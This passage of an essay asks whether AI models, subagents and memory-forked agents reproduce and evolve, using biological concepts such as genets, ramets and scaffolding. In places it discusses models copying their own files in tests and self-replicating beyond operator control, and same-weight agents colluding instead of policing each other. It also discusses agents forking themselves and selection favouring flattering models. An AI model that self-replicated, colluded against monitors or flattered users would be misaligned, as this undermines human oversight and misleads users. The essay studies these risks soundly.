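Griesemer's account of scaffolding leads to a similar result. He defines developmental scaffolding as an interaction that helps a developing thing gain capacities it would otherwise gain more slowly, with more difficulty or not at all, and he argues that HIV counts as a reproducer partly because the cell scaffolds it in this way. Inside a cell, the virus gains the capacity to make more viruses, whereas a model on a chip gains the capacity to answer questions, not to make models.

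This argument doesn't depend on whether loading a model counts as reproduction. Godfrey-Smith considers strawberry runners a doubtful case of reproduction, but he argues that a process merely *like* reproduction is enough for Darwinian change if the runners vary and pass on their differences. Loading a hosted model fails that test because, although the copies multiply, they have no lasting differences and no descendants to inherit them.

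### Groups that reproduce because of where they live

In a data centre, outside machinery copies a model that already has a definite structure. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, by contrast, uses "scaffold" for surroundings that let a loose group produce offspring groups when its members cannot reproduce as a group on their own.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes a pond with reeds. Bacteria have used up most of the oxygen in the water, so cells grow best at the surface, where they need something to hold on to. A single cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat around the stem. Each mat gets heavier and eventually collapses. A cell from another mat can then drift to the bare reed and start a new mat, which will resemble the one the cell came from.

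The mats now vary, die and leave offspring, although no cell has any adaptation for making mats reproduce. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, and drifting cells start new ones. Selection can then act on whole mats. Cells that multiply fast may build a mat that soon collapses, while slower cells that make more glue may build one that lasts long enough to found others.

Rainey's colleagues built an artificial version. They took two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and put equal amounts of each into 60 small wells. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the other 30. They then transferred two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community into separate fresh wells, so 30 parents produced 60 offspring.

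Green cells grow faster than red ones. In a control experiment the researchers chose the 30 parent communities at random, and after 35 rounds green cells had taken over every community. When they chose the parents by colour, yellow communities persisted. Selection on communities overrode selection on cells, even though the communities could not reproduce unless someone moved the samples.

Rainey expects groups to eventually stop needing such help. Suppose only one in ten offspring communities resembles its parent. If a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises this to half, communities with that mutant will survive more often and soon replace the rest. Bourrat, in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, calls this kind of change endogenization, in which properties imposed by the surroundings become the group's own.

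There is less evidence for this step. In mathematical models, cells evolve interactions that keep the colour mix stable, and offspring communities still resemble their parents after the modellers remove the scaffold. The red and green bacteria themselves have not done this. Mat-forming bacteria have come closer. In laboratory experiments, they evolved a life cycle that alternates between cells that build the mat and cells that disperse.

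### A device that children inherit

In Rainey's proposal for humans, a law takes the place of the experimenter. AI devices don't reproduce, but a government could require everyone to carry one and require parents to have its contents copied onto a new device for each child. The device's advice would affect a person's health, choice of partner and perhaps number of children. Since children would inherit both the genes and the device's contents, Rainey argues that a person and their device would together become a unit of selection.

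He sees little difference in principle between this and the early history of the complex cells that make up animals and plants, which began when one microbe came to live inside another. People could manage without the device at first, but he expects continued selection to make them depend on it. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. He thinks inheritance from one parent would be the most powerful, because mitochondria inherited from both would probably come into conflict at the child's expense. He also worries that governments or religious groups could put their own aims into what children inherit.

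One objection is that people have always handed down tools, and a hammer also affects its owner's prospects. Rainey accepts that the cases are strikingly similar, but he argues that a hammer hardly responds to its owner, whereas AI learns from a person and can change what that person does next. The two could therefore adapt to each other quickly. That is a good reason to expect faster change, but it doesn't make inheritance more reliable.

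Hosted models make the inheritance less reliable. Rainey published the proposal before the rapid rise of large language models, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* notes. He pictured algorithms that grow different from one person's device to the next. A hosted model is the same for every family that uses it, and when the operator replaces it, they all get the new one. Only memory files and settings could be passed down in one family and not another. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got microbes strictly from their mothers and picked up none later. The equivalent condition for AI is broken when a teenager drops her parents' assistant for the one her friends use.

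Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in the journal PNAS in 2025. They argue that as humans and AI come to depend on each other, the two could function as one integrated individual, with selection acting on the whole (Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints the passage). That whole could be larger than one person with one device. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes them to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI. An argument Rainey made in 2023 counts against treating such hybrids as reproducers. He wrote that one society can displace another, as grey squirrels displaced red ones in parts of Britain, without producing offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

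Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats reproduction as the deciding criterion. He classes current models as systems that persist without descent and describes two ways a human–AI composite could come to have offspring of its own.

In his second route, AI systems reproduce and vary independently, and then form partnerships with people. The AI systems and people would start as separate lineages, as the two ancient microbes did. Their interests could conflict, so they would need some way to punish cheating or choose partners.

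In the third route, which is the inherited device again, AI never has a lineage of its own and becomes part of what human parents pass on. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces a new component from within and then reproduces together with it. Living things do sometimes produce new evolving populations from within. For example, the facial tumours that spread between Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and have evolved as a separate lineage ever since. But the tumours still harm their hosts, so they are evidence that a new lineage can arise this way, not that it will merge with its source.

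Businesses might become units of selection before families do. They vary and compete, but researchers who apply Darwinian ideas to firms have found it hard to say how one reproduces. Rainey suggests that a firm could encode its routines, training and decision rules in AI software. Somebody could then copy the software to a new site and recruit new people, producing a second firm that resembles the first. He expects such firms to favour employees who comply with the software. Franchises already do something similar with manuals, but AI might make the copying more faithful.

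In any such merger, people might not end up in charge. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they invented AI.

### Who controls the copying

Another exchange in PNAS, in 2026, was about who controls the reproduction of AI systems. In a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two kinds of setting. In breeder settings, humans choose the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem settings, selection arises in open environments without that control. The three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under absolute, centralised human control,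 according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

Hosting a model is about as close to animal husbandry as current AI gets, because one company decides which files its machines load. Open-weight models are harder to classify. Müller and his co-authors argue that when many users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify models, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry.

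Boudry replied in a letter called "Domesticated, not feral". In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, often without realising what they were doing. In his view, selection becomes blind only when AI systems reproduce in the wild without human supervision, which he agrees would be dangerous.

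A company that controls the copying of its models may not control which traits get copied. If flattery keeps customers coming back, a flattering model will run on more machines, whether or not anyone at the company wanted flattery. Boudry would still call this breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from people's pursuit of profit. That seems fair about who is responsible, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since the company may not know which trait it is selecting.

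Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes this risk, but notes that people bred dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That precedent is weaker for a hosted model, because a fault the operator misses is present in every loaded copy, whereas misjudging a puppy leaves a kennel with one bad dog.

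Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but say regulators must be able to measure it. They would check whether a system can copy itself or start new instances, what it passes on, how it varies, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. They sum this up in the question "Can this system become a lineage?" A model that only a scheduler copies, from a master file, cannot.

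Müller and colleagues point out that some models have been able to copy their own files in tests. A model that did this outside a test would still need storage, chips and electricity, so it would remain a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. But its own output would do the work of the scheduler and of the engineers who decide what to load. The hosted model differed most from the virus in this part of the table, and the change here would be in the reproducer as well as the scaffold.

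If each new copy ran and made further copies, the model would also have a line of descent, instead of every copy coming directly from one master file, and any alteration could pass to later copies. The operator could still look for the copies and shut down their machines, but unless it found them all, the survivors would tend to be the ones that were hardest to find.

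## Thousands of agents running one model: growth or reproduction

An agent can start another agent without copying any weights. It sends a request to the program that runs it, and the program sends the new agent's text to the same hosted model, so thousands of agents can share one set of weights. They could be a population of thousands or one individual that has grown very large. Botanists have argued for decades over the same question about plants that spread by roots and runners.

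### 10,000 agents on one problem

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions each with a $1 million prize. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 88 hours later, one group proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once on an internal model still in training.

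Agents could send messages within their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to show that fluids always flow smoothly and others to show that they don't always do so. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems and put this solution in their prompts. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from every group, and wrote new prompts from them. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it partway through the work.

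The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so most of what an agent wrote probably never reached another agent.

### What a subagent receives and returns

In OpenAI's account, the researchers launched the agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software work, an agent can also start other agents. If the library asks it to repair the catalogue's code, the lead agent can hand parts of the job to subagents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes what they pass to each other.

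A subagent normally starts with a system prompt for its role, a task message from the lead agent, and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the lead's conversation or the files the lead has already read. It uses the same model as the lead unless someone chooses another. It works in its own conversation, and only its final message goes back to the lead.

A subagent stops when it finishes, reaches its step limit, hits an error or is told to stop. The program keeps its transcript for 30 days by default. During that time it can usually restart the subagent with its full history, so a finished subagent is only dormant.

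Subagents can also start subagents. In July 2026 Claude Code allowed five levels, so if every agent started three, one request could produce 363 subagents. By November developers could set their own limits on depth, number and spending. Anthropic advises setting these limits particularly with Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models. A trait of the weights therefore affects how many subagents appear. For that model, Claude Code's standard system prompt includes an instruction not to start subagents unless asked.

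### Aphids, dandelions and aspens

Dandelions can make seeds without fertilisation, and aphids go through periods of breeding without sex. In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed that all the dandelions or aphids descended asexually from one fertilised egg count as a single evolutionary individual.

Godfrey-Smith gives a series of examples that make it less strange to see a clone of separate plants as one organism. The branches of an oak are parts of one tree. The trunks in an aspen grove grow from one root system, so they resemble branches that are connected underground. A violet's runners are thin and break easily, but new violets form in much the same way as aspen trunks. Janzen extended the argument to seeds and called the dandelion clone "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

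The botanist John Harper supplied the terms for this debate, "genet" and "ramet", also in 1977. *Plant individuality* (Clarke 2012) defines a genet as everything that has grown from one fertilised egg. A ramet is a physically coherent plant, such as a tree or bush, that another ramet has produced by growth. An aspen grove can therefore be one genet with thousands of ramets.

The number of offspring depends on whether we count genets or ramets as individuals. Suppose a strawberry seedling makes four new plants by runners, and each of the five plants then sets two seeds that grow. On the genet view, the five plants are one individual with ten offspring. On the ramet view, the first plant has six offspring, four by runner and two by seed, and the others have two each.

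Harper took the genet view and treated new shoots as growth. If a genet has 100 shoots, gains 30 and loses 10, it grows to 120. Botanists can use this growth to estimate reproductive success, since more shoots usually mean more seeds. The estimate fails for plants that never set seed. All the *Hydrilla* in Florida is female, so its fitness is zero on the genet view. But it spreads by tubers and detached buds and chokes waterways across the state, so it is extremely successful on the ramet view.

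Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea behind Janzen's count, that genetically identical things must be parts of one individual. If that were true, a bacterium that divided without mutating would have grown rather than reproduced. Bacteria and viruses clearly evolve, so reproduction can't require genetic novelty. Members of a clone aren't strictly identical either, because mutations accumulate as cells divide. He estimates that even two cells in one human body, each 40 divisions from their common ancestor, would differ by about 144 single-letter mutations.

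### Counting the agents both ways

A model's nearest equivalent to a fertilised egg is the training run that produced its weights. If we count genets, the Navier–Stokes agents were parts of one individual that grew to about 10,000 agents and had no offspring while it worked on the problem. If we count ramets, there were at least 10,000 births, but they count as offspring only if one agent was the parent of another. In Claude Code, the parentage is clear because a particular agent starts each subagent.

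OpenAI's switch to a further trained model partway through a proof complicates the genet count. If a genet is everything with identical genes, the switch replaced one individual with another. Clarke instead defines a genet by its origin, because the cells that grow from one egg soon stop being genetically identical. By her definition, the clone remained the same individual after the switch, provided that further training continues a model rather than making a new one.

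Lo and Zhao cite the same 10,000 agents as instances that one failure could affect together. In their selection model, each individual inherits a probability of behaving in a particular way, lives for one generation, reproduces asexually and dies. The 10,000 agents provided no more variation for selection to act on than the 100 loaded copies of Gemma did, so the selection model applies more naturally to competition between AI systems than to the agents within a single run.

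Having the same weights doesn't make the agents one individual, for the reason Godfrey-Smith gave about bacteria. A better argument for growth is that an ordinary subagent leaves no successors. One popular criterion treats something as part of a larger organism if it can spread its genes only by contributing to the success of the whole. Clarke points out that by this standard many insect colonies are organisms and their sterile workers are parts. A subagent that checks one file, reports and stops is in a similar position, because it affects the spread of its weights only by helping the whole job succeed, which may lead the library to keep using the model.

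Subagents are less sterile than workers or nerve cells. Each one uses the full weights and could start others if the program allowed it, but Claude Code did not give subagents at the fifth level the tool for doing so. Plant cells are a closer comparison, since most cells from a tree can grow into a new tree with careful treatment.

A subagent also begins with a bottleneck, as a seed does. The seed starts from one cell and the subagent from a fairly short text. An agent copied with its memory is more like a runner, which contains many cells and can carry several genotypes into the new plant.

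Clarke suggests looking for the mechanisms that determine where selection can act, such as the separation of germ line and body in animals. She argues that plants have their own mechanisms, and that individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once. In Claude Code, unchanging weights and fresh conversations similarly determine where selection can act, because whatever a subagent learns is lost to later ones unless it reaches them as text.

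### Three generations of subagents

Suppose the library wants to remove duplicate records from its catalogue. A lead agent starts three subagents, each of them starts three more, and all report back. If we count each agent as an individual (a ramet), the lead has three offspring and nine grandchildren. If we count all the agents together as one individual (a genet), that individual grew to 13 parts and then shrank. Selection doesn't occur in either case, because the next day's lead agent starts from the same files regardless of which subagents did well.

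The library could change this by having each subagent pass its written method, occasionally altered, to the subagents it starts. It could also let subagents that find more duplicates start more successors. Suppose the first generation has two subagents. One uses method A, which compares only titles, and may start one successor. The other uses method B, which also compares publication dates, and may start three. One of these three adds a rule to ignore punctuation, producing method C, and finds enough duplicates to be allowed five successors.

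| Generation | Subagents using A | Subagents using B | Subagents using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The share of subagents using method A falls from half to one in twelve, while the share using C rises from none to five in twelve. The subagents now meet Lewontin's three conditions, so they count as offspring for the purposes of selection. All 18 use the same weights, so what they inherit is the text.

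Each part of the arrangement is necessary. If the lead agent wrote new instructions for every subagent, the same family tree could appear without any inheritance. If every subagent could start exactly two successors, B's better results would give it no advantage over A.

Claude Code has places where such a text could persist. A subagent can keep a directory of notes between sessions, and the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file, whichever is less, into the system prompt. But later subagents with the same role and access to the directory all read and edit the same notes, so the notes may improve as a shared manual does, without competition between separate lineages. Users can also copy and edit the files that define a subagent's role, and the resulting versions could compete for users.

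In the Navier–Stokes run, some ideas spread further than others. A solution from nearly 100 agents went into the prompts of agents that had been working on other problems, and Codex later selected ideas from all the groups. But prompts compiled from many groups have no single parent, and OpenAI sent them to agents that were already running, so this looks more like learning within one large individual than descent from agent to agent.

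### The Pando problem

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applied the aspen comparison to AI in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is an aspen clone in Utah with about 47,000 trunks. The individual could be a single trunk, since felling one leaves the others standing, or the whole clone, which by some estimates is the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit argues that people make a similar choice, usually without noticing, when they say that an AI schemes or wants to escape from a data centre. Nobody asks whether a climber's body or mind reached the top of Everest, but with an AI, the thing that has the goal might be a conversation, a model, a series of models with one name, a character, or many similar AIs together.

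Some safety plans depend on AIs checking one another as rivals, but agents with shared weights or training might coordinate without exchanging a message. Kulveit illustrates the problem by suggesting that readers hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fight. One person controls both hands, so it is much easier to fake a fight than to have a real one. He advises researchers to test whether a conclusion about safety still holds if they draw the boundaries of the individual differently.

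One reader compared instances of a model to brain hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected, which still largely cooperate, perhaps because they developed together. If developers train a model to divide tasks among instances of itself, those instances may learn to act as parts of something larger, and may keep cooperating when told to police each other. The reader was unsure how far the analogy goes, but it suggests that training could make subagents more like body cells than they are now. Another reader described agent programs whose parts use different models and leave notes for later instances, and thought these programs resembled organisations more than any of Kulveit's individuals.

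AIs can also share interests without sharing weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two conversations with one model that solve different parts of a mathematics problem and receive a reward for their combined result. A developer could equally have two different models take turns in one conversation and train them as a single player. Lawyers face a related difficulty in identifying which AI is responsible for a harm, because, as *How to Count AIs* notes, even now a "single" agent is often a collection of instances of several models.

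Kulveit sees no unique answer to what the individual is in Pando, and different purposes may need different answers. There is less freedom to choose when the purpose is to predict evolution. Clarke cites mathematical work showing that the genet and ramet views are not equivalent under even roughly realistic assumptions, such as crowding. Counting only models in the catalogue example would miss the spread of method C to five of the twelve subagents, because the model remains one unchanged individual. If every subagent counted, an ordinary Claude Code session might have 363 births, even though nothing in that population could evolve.

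## Agents forked together with their memory

A subagent's notes usually disappear when its job ends, but some agents run for months and build up a record of their users and their work. On several platforms, this record is stored as ordinary files. Anyone who can copy the files can fork the agent, creating a second agent that starts with everything the first one wrote down.

### What a fork copies

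Hermes Agent, a program from the AI developer Nous Research, keeps each agent in a directory called a profile. According to Nous Research's *Profiles*, the directory contains settings, keys for outside services, past conversations, scheduled jobs and a file that describes the agent's personality. It also contains skills (written procedures for particular tasks) and two memory files, one about the agent's work and one about its user. The program puts both memory files into the system prompt at the start of each session. *Agent workspace* describes a similar arrangement on another platform, OpenClaw, where users can edit the file that holds the agent's operating instructions.

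Suppose the library runs its enquiry assistant on Hermes and opens a new branch. A technician runs a clone command and names the second agent. Hermes copies the settings, the personality file, the skills and both memory files into a new directory. It copies most keys too, but not the messaging accounts, because an account on a service such as Telegram can serve only one agent at a time. Past conversations and scheduled jobs stay with the original agent. A fuller version of the command copies nearly everything else, but it still leaves out the conversations and the jobs, because copied jobs would run twice.

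The two agents still use the same weights because their settings specify the same hosted model. They also run the same program code, and an update adds new standard skills to every profile on the machine. Some subscription logins stay shared too, because if each agent had its own copy, the first to renew it would lock the other out.

After the fork, each agent writes only to its own memory. After a month, the agent at the new branch may have noted that most of its readers want help with homework, while the original has pages about local history. A reader who asks both for "something on the war" could get quite different answers from the same weights.

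### Fission or budding

A bacterium reproduces by fission, splitting across the middle into two cells of about the same size. Some flatworms tear themselves in two, and each piece grows back the parts it lacks. The tail piece is as much a part of the old worm as the head piece, so neither is clearly the parent. The parent is easier to identify in budding. A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, grows a miniature hydra that drops off its side. Baker's yeast also buds, and each bud leaves a scar on the mother cell that is visible under a microscope.

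By default, cloning a Hermes agent resembles budding, because the original keeps its conversations, jobs and accounts while the new agent gets only copied files. The memory files are identical at first, so they don't show which agent is older. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether two processes with the same memory are both the original. It treats the model as replaceable but requires the agent's identity, memory and own code to continue. Two complete copies would both meet that standard, so another criterion is needed to decide between them, and the paper also raises the question of who may authorise a successor.

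When one copy keeps the user's account and the other starts afresh, the fork is better described as budding than as fission, but only because of how the technician set it up. The account is external to the agent, more like a bird's territory than a part of its body. If the technician instead closes the old account, gives each copy a new one and deletes the original directory, the same copying is fission.

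A population grows equally fast either way, because one agent becomes two. The account can still distort selection. Readers already know the agent that has it, so the library may keep that agent even if its notes are worse. Copying doesn't pass on this advantage, because the new agent gets no account. To select for good notes, the library would have to test the copies under similar conditions.

### 200 notes and three copies

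Hermes's built-in memory is small. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives limits of 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and 1,375 for its notes on the user, so 200 notes could average only about 18 characters each. The AI company Letta has a system with more room. Letta's *MemFS* describes an agent whose identity, notes and skills are stored as text files in Git, a program that records every change and can combine different versions.

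Suppose the library's agent has 200 notes in a system like this. The library forks the agent into three copies, A, B and C, and sends each a similar mix of enquiries for a month. B deletes ten of its inherited notes because they are out of date.

| Copy | Notes inherited | Deleted | Added | Notes after a month | Enquiries resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 20 | 220 | 70% |
| B | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 | 80% |
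| C | 200 | 0 | 30 | 230 | 72% |

The library keeps B, deletes the other two and forks B into three. Each new copy starts with 230 notes, 190 from the first agent and 40 from B. The 50 notes that A and C wrote are gone. The new copies then add and delete notes of their own, so they will differ when the library chooses between them next month.

The copies share their weights and inherit only text, as did the subagents that cleaned up the catalogue. This text, the agent's memory, varies because each copy had different conversations and wrote different things down. In Hull's terms, the memory is the replicator, and the working agent, including its weights and tools, is the interactor.

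The library chose among whole agents, so all of B's new notes spread together. Three rules about inter-library loans might account for B's score, and the other 37 notes might be useless or wrong. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a gene variant becomes common because it sits near a useful one.

B may also have been lucky. It scored 80%, 6 points above the three copies' average of 74%. If new copies of B score 80% before they write any notes of their own, they have inherited the whole advantage, and heritability is 1 by the breeders' rule. If they score 77%, heritability is 0.5. If they score 74%, heritability is 0, which means B's good month was chance and selecting it did not improve the scores.

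The parent agent plays a limited part in the copying. It wrote the notes, but the clone command copies the directory whatever it contains. By default, though, a Hermes agent's terminal has the same file access as its user, so an agent could probably run the command itself.

### Learning passes straight to the copies

When the library forks an agent together with its memory, the copy inherits what the agent learned. If B learns in the morning that a publisher has changed its loan rules and writes this down, a copy made in the afternoon will have the note. A moth's offspring, by contrast, inherit nothing that the moth learned, because its eggs come from a separate line of cells. The early naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals passed on what they acquired in life. He was wrong about animals such as giraffes, but his idea describes these agents fairly well.

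Organisms without a separate germ line are a closer comparison, though not an exact one. A mutation in the body of a hydra can pass to its buds, but the mutation is an accident, whereas B wrote its note in response to something that happened. Some bacteria do store pieces of DNA from viruses that attack them, and their descendants inherit the pieces and the resistance they provide.

Part of the barrier remains. As in any other use of a released model, the agent's experience doesn't change the weights. Hermes also doesn't copy past conversations when it clones an agent, so the clone doesn't inherit lessons the agent never wrote down.

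Copying a memory file reproduces it exactly, including any wrong notes. Most of the variation between forks therefore arises later, when the agents edit their own memories as they work. This editing is inexact, and useful notes can disappear when an agent condenses its memory to save space. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment in which such condensing lost 60% of the facts.

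When agents directly inherit learning, it is also harder to tell whether selection caused an improvement. Tablan and his colleagues ran agents through 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank four times, without changing any weights. After a failed task, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for similar cases. An agent running the model Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, although nobody had copied or discarded any agents. An agent without a memory showed no such improvement. If the library's agents get better every month, they might therefore have done so without forks. The library could check by sometimes choosing at random which copy to keep, as Rainey's colleagues did with their bacteria.

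### When copies merge again

Suppose the library merges A, B and C instead of deleting two of them. Git compares each copy with the original 200 notes. It accepts B's ten deletions if neither A nor C changed those notes, and it keeps everything that any of the three added. The merged agent has three parents and 280 notes, of which 190 are old and 90 are new. If A and C rewrote the same note about opening hours differently, Git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to choose. If they wrote the same fact in separate files, Git keeps both files.

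Merging makes descent a network instead of a tree. This doesn't rule out the comparison with organisms, since every moth has two parents and bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Merging also allows a kind of selection that forking alone does not. The library could keep B's rules about loans and drop B's bad notes, so that good notes from different copies end up together, much as sex brings together good genes from different parents.

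There is some evidence that combining experience helps agents. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents scored 73.1% with skills drawn from the experience of several models, and between 36.0% and 59.4% with skills from a single model. The combined skills came from different models rather than from forks of one agent, so the gain from merging forks might well be smaller.

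The idea of descent fits less well when agents merge often. If the library merged its three agents every night, they would start each morning with the same notes, and hardly any differences between them would last long enough for selection to act on. Selection could still act on individual notes. Letta's *Shared memory* describes a similar arrangement, in which several agents attach the same collection of files and pull in one another's changes. A note can then reach an agent that is neither the parent nor the offspring of the one that wrote it.

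Some forks don't produce a new agent. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes subagents that each get a temporary copy of the memory, study a different part of the agent's history and then merge their findings into the main version. The copies last only as long as the job, so this is more like learning within one individual. Users can also fork a conversation so that it continues in two directions, but Letta's *Fork Conversation* specifies that both conversations belong to the same agent.

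### The same memory in a different model

The library could also change one line in its agent's settings and run the same notes on another company's model. Letta's *Context Constitution* advertises that agents can move between models without losing their memory. The files do survive the move, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they are as useful afterwards.

Tablan and colleagues gave two models each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with notes from Claude Sonnet 5, whose own rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. Mistral Large with notes therefore did better than Claude Sonnet 5 without them. These were single runs, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly reports that a memory developed on one mid-sized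 model improved every other model that received it. The gain depended on what the model already did well. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points on retail tasks but only one point on airline tasks, where it already scored close to 90.

Notes borrowed from another model can also lower a model's performance. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion weights the notes of a related model with 32 billion. The smaller model's score fell from 42.7% to 34.1% on a programming test and from 52.2% to 50.6% on a mathematics test, though it rose slightly on two other tests. They think notes mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote them.

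The form of the notes also seems to matter. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) cites a study by Goyal and Ray in which notes in a fixed format transferred reliably between models, while condensed prose notes raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), Kim, Kang and colleagues moved notes between kinds of programming task. General lessons raised a model's average score from 52.3% to 56.0%, while records of the exact commands raised it only to 53.4%.

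If notes keep most of their usefulness when moved to a new model, one could say that the notes are what is inherited and the weights are part of the environment, as soil is for a plant. If the notes lose that usefulness, the weights look more like the rest of the genome, which a gene needs to have its usual effect.

Differences in weights matter for selection only if they follow lines of descent. Suppose half of a company's agents run on one model and half on another, and every fork keeps its parent's setting. The choice of model is then an inherited difference that selection can act on, even though the fork copies only the model's name. If the company instead switches all its agents to a new model on the same day, their environment changes, and notes that suited the old model may stop helping. In the library's example, every copy used the same model throughout, so the result is the same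 whether we treat the model as inherited or as part of the environment.

### Machines that build their successors

A Hermes agent's memory is passive while the program copies it. In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) built agents whose own parts do the copying. The design follows a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1948. The machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as text to copy into the offspring.

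In Dalek, the description contains the code for all the machine's components and the rules by which they run. The parent builds only the offspring's construction component and sends it the description, and the offspring builds the rest of itself. This process is much closer to the reproduction of a virus or even a bacterium than to photocopying a page, because a random text in place of the description would build nothing. The offspring's construction of itself also resembles the development that Griesemer requires for reproduction, though no material passes from parent to offspring. The host computer supplies storage, processing and a network connection. The language model that writes new components runs elsewhere, so the offspring inherits the code that calls the model but not its weights.

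Each machine also keeps a ledger of what has happened to it, and the offspring starts with an empty one. Xie defines an individual as a description together with a history. By this definition, a parent and an offspring with identical descriptions are still two individuals, and the parent is the one with the older ledger.

In the first experiment, Xie asked a machine to write a word into a file and read it back. The machine could already run code that did this, but it had no lasting component that its offspring could inherit. The model wrote a file-handling component, which was installed after two failed tests and a successful third. The offspring inherited an exact copy of the component, but not the file that the parent had written. Experience thus reaches the next generation only if the machine makes it part of its description.

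In another experiment, Xie removed the component that controls reproduction, and the machine could no longer produce offspring. Xie then sent the machine a specification of what the component had to do, but not the old code. The model wrote a new version that was implemented differently. The machine used this version to produce an offspring, which used its inherited copy to produce a third generation.

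Harmful changes were inherited too. Each machine in a group of three was supposed to restart any neighbour that stopped. When Xie shut one down, its neighbour failed to restart it because the model had written a command in the wrong form and the offspring had inherited the mistake. Xie diagnosed the fault and described it to the offspring, whose model wrote a corrected component in about 70 seconds.

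A fourth experiment changed the rules by which the machine runs, so that every line in the ledger carried an extra mark. The parent's ledger stayed the same, but the ledgers of its offspring and the next generation had the mark. Xie wrote the change himself and used a scripted stand-in instead of a live model, as he did in a fifth experiment, which tested recovery from crashes and damage.

Xie therefore specified the variation in every case, by setting a task, supplying a specification or writing the new code. The model chose only how to carry out some of the changes. He ran each live-model experiment once, although an earlier attempt at the file-handling test had failed when the model wrote a component for that one task and never used it. Xie then rewrote the model's instructions. The results show that a machine of this kind can pass a new component to its descendants, but not how often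 it would succeed.

The experiments also lacked competition. If the model had written five versions of the missing component, each for a separate machine, some might have left more descendants than others. Xie's machines had heredity and some variation, but he did not test whether the variation affected how many offspring a machine left.

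## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models: offspring or later stages

Xie's machines passed new components to their offspring through a written description. Most new models are made more simply, by downloading a weight file, changing the weights and uploading the result. Hugging Face holds hundreds of thousands of models with a recorded parent, and researchers draw family trees of them. These are family trees in the biological sense only if changing a model makes a new one, rather than taking the old one to a later stage, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth.

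### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models. They linked parents and children using entries where uploaders can name the model they started from. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 children, five fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other lines of descent in the collection run to nearly 40 generations.

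To measure family resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short record of details such as licence, languages and task. They compared how often each term appeared in two models' records, giving more weight to rare terms. They used only the 191,072 fine-tuning links, leaving out merges so that no model would have more than one parent.

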